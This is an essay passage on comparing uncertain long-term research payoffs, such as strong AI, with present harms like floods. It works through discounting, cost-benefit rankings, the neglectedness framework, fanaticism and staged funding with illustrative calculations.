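Even if the savings are as large as the IEA hopes, they do not justify most AI spending. Software that controls the heating in an office block needs far less computing than a leading language model. The IEA's savings come from AI that already exists, so a funder who wanted them would pay factories and grid operators to install it. Strong AI might one day save far more by inventing better technology, but the agency did not try to estimate that.

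At a conference in Washington in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued for waiting for AI to produce inventions that address climate change. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway because people were not organised to meet them, and added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." Schmidt invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the matter.

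The AI Now Institute objected that the remark skips over politics. Stern and colleagues are far more hopeful about AI, but they argue that markets will not direct it towards cutting emissions by themselves and that governments have to do so. Hayhoe also thinks regulation matters, because AI's effect on the climate depends on how companies build, power and use data centres.

Schmidt's bet also assumes that limiting emissions would hold AI back, but the likely cost suggests the effect could be small. At $100 a tonne, avoiding the 180 million tonnes that the world's data centres emit each year would cost $18 billion a year, about 2.4% of what the four largest builders plan to spend in 2026. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because a company can build a data centre in a year or two but may then wait much longer for clean power. Making companies wait would slow AI down, but letting them burn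 gas in the meantime and charging them for the damage would slow it only a little and would raise money for climate work that AI companies do not now pay for.

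## How to weigh a distant, uncertain payoff against a present harm

Most AI money would never have gone to flood walls or vaccines, but a legislature dividing a science budget or a donor with a billion dollars to give does have to choose between AI research and such projects. They must compare a benefit that may arrive in thirty years, or never, with a flood that may come next spring. Scientists, economists and charity advisers have each proposed ways to make this comparison.

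### Weinberg's grades for the sciences

Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, expected governments to have to choose between whole fields of science. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), he argued that panels of specialists could not make that choice for them, because specialists always want more money for their own field.

He proposed that specialists ask whether the field was ready to make progress and whether its people were competent. Outsiders would then ask whether the field served a worthwhile technology, informed neighbouring sciences, or helped with social goals such as health and defence. He gave the outsiders' questions more weight and applied them to five fields.

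| Field | Ready, with good people? | Useful to others? | Weinberg's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | yes | yes | as much support as it can absorb |
| High-energy physics | yes | hardly | poor value, unless East and West shared it |
| Nuclear energy | yes | yes | strong support |
| Behavioural sciences | good people, unsure how to proceed | yes | support, but on a small scale for now |
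| Manned space flight | good people, unknown dangers | hardly | hard to justify as science |

He was right about molecular biology. His worst forecast was in nuclear energy, his own field, where he admitted to bias. He thought that a tenth of the effort going into manned space flight could, within ten to fifteen years, produce reactors that breed their own fuel. Several countries spent heavily on such reactors, but very few operate today.

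A funder cannot tell from these grades how much to spend, or whether a high grade on one question makes up for a low grade on another. The grades also don't go below zero, so the method can't account for a field that might succeed and do great damage.

Weinberg exempted "Little Science" from the outsiders' questions. He thought a society that pays for some music can also pay for competent research of no use to anyone else, as long as it stays cheap. SETI is still cheap enough to qualify, which supports the case for giving it a small protected share of funding. Strong AI research would have qualified in 2010 but is far too expensive now.

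In a second paper, from 1964, Weinberg argued that applied research should compete with other ways of reaching the same goal. Someone with $200 million a year to slow population growth in India, for example, should compare research on contraceptives with handing out existing ones. By that rule, AI research meant to help the climate belongs in the climate budget and has to do more good than spending the same money on power lines. Weinberg also noticed that scientists who are asked to solve a social problem usually recommend more science, which is a reason to be cautious when the heads of AI companies recommend more AI.

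### Ranking projects by costs and benefits

The Copenhagen Consensus, which the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg launched in 2004, compared causes by converting their costs and benefits into dollars. Eight economists considered what rich countries should do with an extra $50 billion over five years. They rated programmes against HIV/AIDS and malaria "very good" and three plans to limit climate change "bad". The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Outcomes* describes a similar exercise in 2008, in which the panel questioned each paper's author and two critics before ranking more than 30 proposals.

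In *Seeking a global solution*, the economist Jeffrey Sachs argued that the 2004 panel had answered the wrong question. He pointed out that such a small budget favoured small projects, and that the panel had no natural scientists or public-health specialists and had five days to consider 32 proposals. Rich countries had already promised to work towards aid targets that would add some $140 billion a year, so he thought they could pay for both health and climate work.

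Sachs also objected that the main climate proposal, a carbon tax, had an estimated return of $2 for every dollar. A panel short of money could sensibly rank the tax below a project returning $10, but it had no reason to call the tax bad unless it doubted the estimate. The panel did have grounds for doubt, because the climate paper used a far lower discount rate than the others, according to The Economist, which backed the project. The magazine saw this as a strength of the method, because writing down the numbers exposes such differences and lets people allow for them.

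That is an advantage, but someone still has to choose the discount rate. In a later ranking, one climate project returned $16 per dollar at 4% and $28.50 at 3%, and the panel used 4%. *The Copenhagen conundrum* recounts that critics also doubted whether anyone could separate benefits from values in this way.

Long-horizon research may also be left out of a ranking because too little is known to judge it. A Copenhagen Consensus panel on climate excluded some proposals for this reason, though it accepted that some of them might prove valuable. A funder who followed that rule in 2010 would have excluded research on strong AI. Research with a long record is easier to include. Economists have decades of data on how agricultural research raises harvests, and it was among the Copenhagen Consensus's twelve "best buys" for poorer countries in 2023.

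### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often compare causes for which nobody has reliable costs. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good done by an extra dollar into three parts:

scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

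Multiplying the parts cancels the percentages and leaves good done per dollar, the same quantity the Copenhagen economists wanted. Splitting it up helps because each part may be easier to guess than the whole. 80,000 Hours, which calls tractability "solvability", scores each part on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much.

On the neglectedness scale, a field that receives $10 million a year scores 8 and one that receives $100 billion scores 0. AI safety would have scored about 8 in the mid-2010s and would score about 3.5 based on donors' plans for 2026. Climate adaptation in developing countries scores about 1, counting only international public money. SETI scores 7 or 8, but that alone does not rank it first, because the other two scores matter as much and are harder to estimate.

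The result also depends on how broadly a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole, simply because it is an unusually promising part of that field. Similarly, storm warnings in the poorest countries look neglected even though climate change as a whole looks crowded.

The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives too much weight to how little others spend. That criticism is fair where returns do not diminish steadily. For example, half a flood wall may protect nobody, so later spending that completes the wall can do more good than the initial spending.

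80,000 Hours regards a gap of three points or less between scores as a close call, and three points is a factor of about thirty. The scores can therefore help a donor find overlooked causes, but they are too coarse for choosing between two decent projects.

### A worked example

A funder who wants a finer comparison can put figures into this formula:

benefit per dollar = (rise in chance of success × value of success × discount factor) ÷ cost
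discount factor = 1 ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that $1 billion of research raises the chance of a $10 trillion benefit, thirty years from now, by 0.1 percentage points. At a discount rate of 3%:

(0.001 × $10 trillion × 0.412) ÷ $1 billion ≈ $4.1 per dollar

The alternative is a flood-defence project that returns an assumed $3 per dollar.

| Discount rate | Chance rises by 0.1 points | Chance rises by 0.01 points |
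|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7.4 | $0.74 |
| 3% | $4.1 | $0.41 |
| 4.2% | $2.9 | $0.29 |
| 5% | $2.3 | $0.23 |
| 8% | $1.0 | $0.10 |

Every discount rate in the table is defensible. Governments of rich countries use rates from 1% to 8%, with an average of 4.2%, and the Copenhagen Consensus used 8% for poorer countries in 2023. The research beats the flood defences at any rate below about 4.1%.

At 3%, the two projects tie if the billion raises the chance of success by one in 1,370 instead of one in 1,000. Nobody can measure that difference for something that has never happened. The $3 estimate for the flood defences is uncertain too, but engineers can check it against records of past floods.

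### When success might do harm

The calculation so far assumes that success is good. Let h be the chance that it turns out badly, V the benefit if it goes well and H the damage if it does not. The value of success becomes:

(1 − h) × V − h × H

This is negative when h is greater than V ÷ (V + H). With V still at $10 trillion and a discount rate of 3%:

| Damage if success goes badly | Flood defences become the better choice when h passes | Research does net harm when h passes |
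|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 14% | 50% |
| $90 trillion | 2.7% | 10% |
| $3.4 quadrillion | 0.08% | 0.3% |

The last row is the loss if everyone in the United States died, valued at $10 million a life. If the harm and the benefit would arrive together, neither the discount rate nor the size of the increase in the chance of success affects whether the research does net harm, so making harmful research more productive only increases the damage.

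Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks a similar question about science in general. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. He weighs this benefit against the danger that advances in biology will let terrorists design new viruses. If there were no danger to civilisation itself, science would be worth speeding up unless the new dangers killed more than about 0.15% of people each year, and the forecasts he uses are well below that.

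The possible end of civilisation makes the answer much less clear. Clancy takes his forecasts from a tournament in which about 170 people debated such risks and revised their estimates. Half were specialists and half were "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions. He calculates from their final answers that the specialists put the yearly risk of extinction about 140 times as high as the superforecasters did. In one version of his model, faster science is a mistake under the specialists' figures for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is vastly higher under the superforecasters' figures.

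Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' view. His model leaves out dangers from AI, partly because companies drive that research, so a funder cannot use it to decide whether to speed up strong AI. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann against the idea of avoiding the dilemma by funding only the safe parts of science. Von Neumann wrote in 1955 that it is never possible "to separate the lions from the lambs".

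### What a ratio of budgets can show

Some advocates try to avoid these estimates by comparing budgets. In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee tells policymakers that a government spending 8,000 times less on AI alignment (making AI act as intended) than on its military must believe the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. That would put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills one person in ten below 0.001%. The surveys Lee cites have median estimates between 2% and 12%.

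The inference fails because a sensible budget depends on what the next dollar achieves as well as on the size of the danger. Take two invented dangers, each of which would do $10 trillion of expected damage if nobody spent anything. Suppose that every $139 billion of military spending halves the damage still expected from an invasion, while every $3.5 billion of safety research does the same for AI. A government should keep spending on each until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of damage:

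military: about $780 billion
safety research: about $38 billion

The dangers are equal and so are the marginal returns, yet one budget is twenty times the other.

Spending in proportion to risk is correct in the special case where 1% more money reduces each danger by the same percentage. Lee assumes roughly this in a footnote and thinks it unlikely that 10% more money could cut military risk by 10% but AI risk by only 0.1%. But in Jones's model of safety spending, his cautious guess implies that 10% more money would cut AI risk by just 0.1%.

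Lee's conclusion holds up better than the argument for it. A 10% increase in an $800 billion military budget costs $80 billion, while a 10% increase in the $0.1 billion that Lee gives for AI safety costs $10 million. If the two dangers were equally large, a dollar for AI safety would do 80 times as much good as a dollar for the military, even on the pessimistic assumption. With the $1.8 billion that donors plan for 2026 in place of Lee's figure, it would do about four times as much.

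One of Lee's readers objected that a budget needs concrete plans, and that nobody knows how to buy AI safety. Lee replied that a country facing a new weapon it could not stop would not cut its defence spending. Lee's reply is a good reason to pay for exploring ideas, but that costs much less than equipping an army. Another reader noted that military spending also pleases constituents, so a budget is poor evidence of what legislators believe about risk.

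### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

A one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion lives has an expected value of ten lives saved, so by that measure it is better than saving nine people for certain. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for accepting every trade of this kind, however small the chance, if the prize is large enough. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues for a rule that does not require fanaticism.

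Refusing such trades also has a drawback. Suppose someone can save a thousand people for certain, then gets a series of offers. Each one multiplies the number of people who would be saved by ten but lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current level. Each offer looks attractive, but after accepting 1,375 of them, the person has a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone. Avoiding that outcome means refusing at least one attractive offer.

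Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory has an unpleasant answer to a series of offers that each add a tiny risk in exchange for a vast gain. A reckless theory accepts every offer, however small the chance of a payoff becomes. A timid theory turns down an offer somewhere, giving up a vast gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other choice is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

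Francis, in *Summary*, gives everyday examples of the two extremes. It would be timid to go without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you have a lottery ticket that might win. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, thinks avoiding fanaticism is worse than accepting it, partly because avoiding it can make today's choice depend on events in ancient Egypt that the choice cannot affect.

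Most funding for AI or climate work does not depend on this dispute. A one-in-a-thousand chance is small but not tiny, and people buy insurance against less likely events. The dispute matters more when the case for funding rests entirely on the size of the payoff. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that cutting the risk of human extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could be worth more than saving a billion lives.

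Nobody can tell whether a particular grant reduces the risk by that much or increases it equally, for instance by helping a company build a more dangerous model. A larger payoff does not solve this, because the harm from a grant that increases the risk would be equally large.

### How much the future counts

Economists often build a discount rate from three numbers:

discount rate = pure time preference + (e × growth in income per person)

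Pure time preference is how much less someone's welfare counts merely because it comes later. The number e describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If e is 1, a dollar matters twice as much to a person with half the income.

Stern's 2006 review of climate change used 0.1% for time preference, 1 for e and 1.3% for growth, which gives an annual discount rate of 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus used roughly 1.5%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5.5%. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as $25 today at Stern's rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's.

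Time preference is mostly a question of values, while growth is a question of fact, although nobody knows what it will be a century ahead. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928 to count later enjoyments for less, and many philosophers agree. Defenders of a higher rate reply that it matches how people save and borrow. Such behavior is good evidence of how people treat their own future, but much weaker evidence of what they owe to people born after them.

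Using a single discount rate for every payoff can also mislead. If strong AI made everyone rich, an extra dollar would matter little, so a funder should discount it heavily. A dollar of protection against a disaster that left people poor would matter more. Income differences today can have an even larger effect. If the flood defences protected people on $5,000 a year and the research benefited people on $50,000, with e at 1, the defences' $3 would count as $30 and exceed the research payoff at every rate in the table.

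Funders also disagree about whether to count people who may never exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years if it did not kill them at once. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if the chance of death, x, satisfied:

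(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

This compares launching at once with never launching, but in Bostrom's fuller models a delay is often better. Discounting future years at 3% would lower the limit to about 44%. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept far less risk, since a catastrophe would prevent those generations from existing, while a delay might do them little harm. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who considers extinction a central concern, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

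### Paying in stages

A funder can pay for a better estimate of the odds rather than stake everything on a guess. In the worked example, suppose the research idea has a one in ten chance of being sound. If it is sound, the full $1 billion raises the chance of success by one percentage point, and if not, it does nothing. The average gain is still 0.1 points, but a $50 million pilot can now test the idea before the funder commits the other $950 million. Any money saved goes to flood defences.

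| Use of $1 billion | Total benefit on the original assumption | Total benefit if the gain is a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| All on the research | $4.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| All on flood defences | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Half on each | $3.6 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Pilot first, with a reliable test | $6.7 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Pilot first, with a poor test | $4.3 billion | $2.4 billion |

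These figures use a 3% discount rate and exclude the time the pilot takes. The reliable test gives the best result if the hopeful assumption is right and loses almost nothing if it is wrong. The poor test rejects half of sound ideas and passes a fifth of unsound ones, so it loses most of the advantage.

A funder needs to decide in advance what result will count, when it is due and who will judge it. Otherwise people may argue about the result afterwards, as they did over DARPA's speech programme. Several small pilots are better than one, as they would have been for strong AI in 2010. 80,000 Hours advises large groups to spread their work over several problems, and counts what they learn from a neglected problem as a benefit in itself.

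Funding in stages suits some causes better than others. A SETI search that finds nothing hardly changes the odds for the next one, so a small, steady budget makes more sense there. Safety researchers can test whether a method catches a model trained to deceive, but not whether it would prevent a catastrophe. Funding in stages is a poor fit for emission cuts because waiting adds to the warming.

When success might be dangerous, the most important stopping point comes after the research succeeds. Bostrom suggests moving quickly to build very capable AI, then pausing briefly before its full release so that developers can study the actual system. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The plan also requires someone who can stop a company when it has the most to gain by continuing.

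### Which disagreements are about facts

| Question | Fact or value? | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How much does another $1 billion change the odds? | fact | pilots and records of past forecasts |
| When would the benefit arrive? | fact | progress on agreed tests |
| Could success do great harm? | fact | studying systems before release |
| How much more does a dollar matter to a poor person? | both | studies of income and well-being, in part |
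| Does a life count for less because it comes later? | value | argument only |
| Do people who may never exist count? | value | argument only |
| Should anyone bet on a tiny chance of a vast prize? | value | argument only |

Over thirty years, factual disagreements can matter more than how heavily a funder discounts the future. Changing the discount rate from 1% to 8% alters the result of the worked example about sevenfold, while the tournament's two groups still differed 140-fold in their estimates of extinction risk after long debate. Over many centuries, values can matter more than any forecast, because a funder who counts every future generation may be weighing trillions of lives against the eight billion people alive today.
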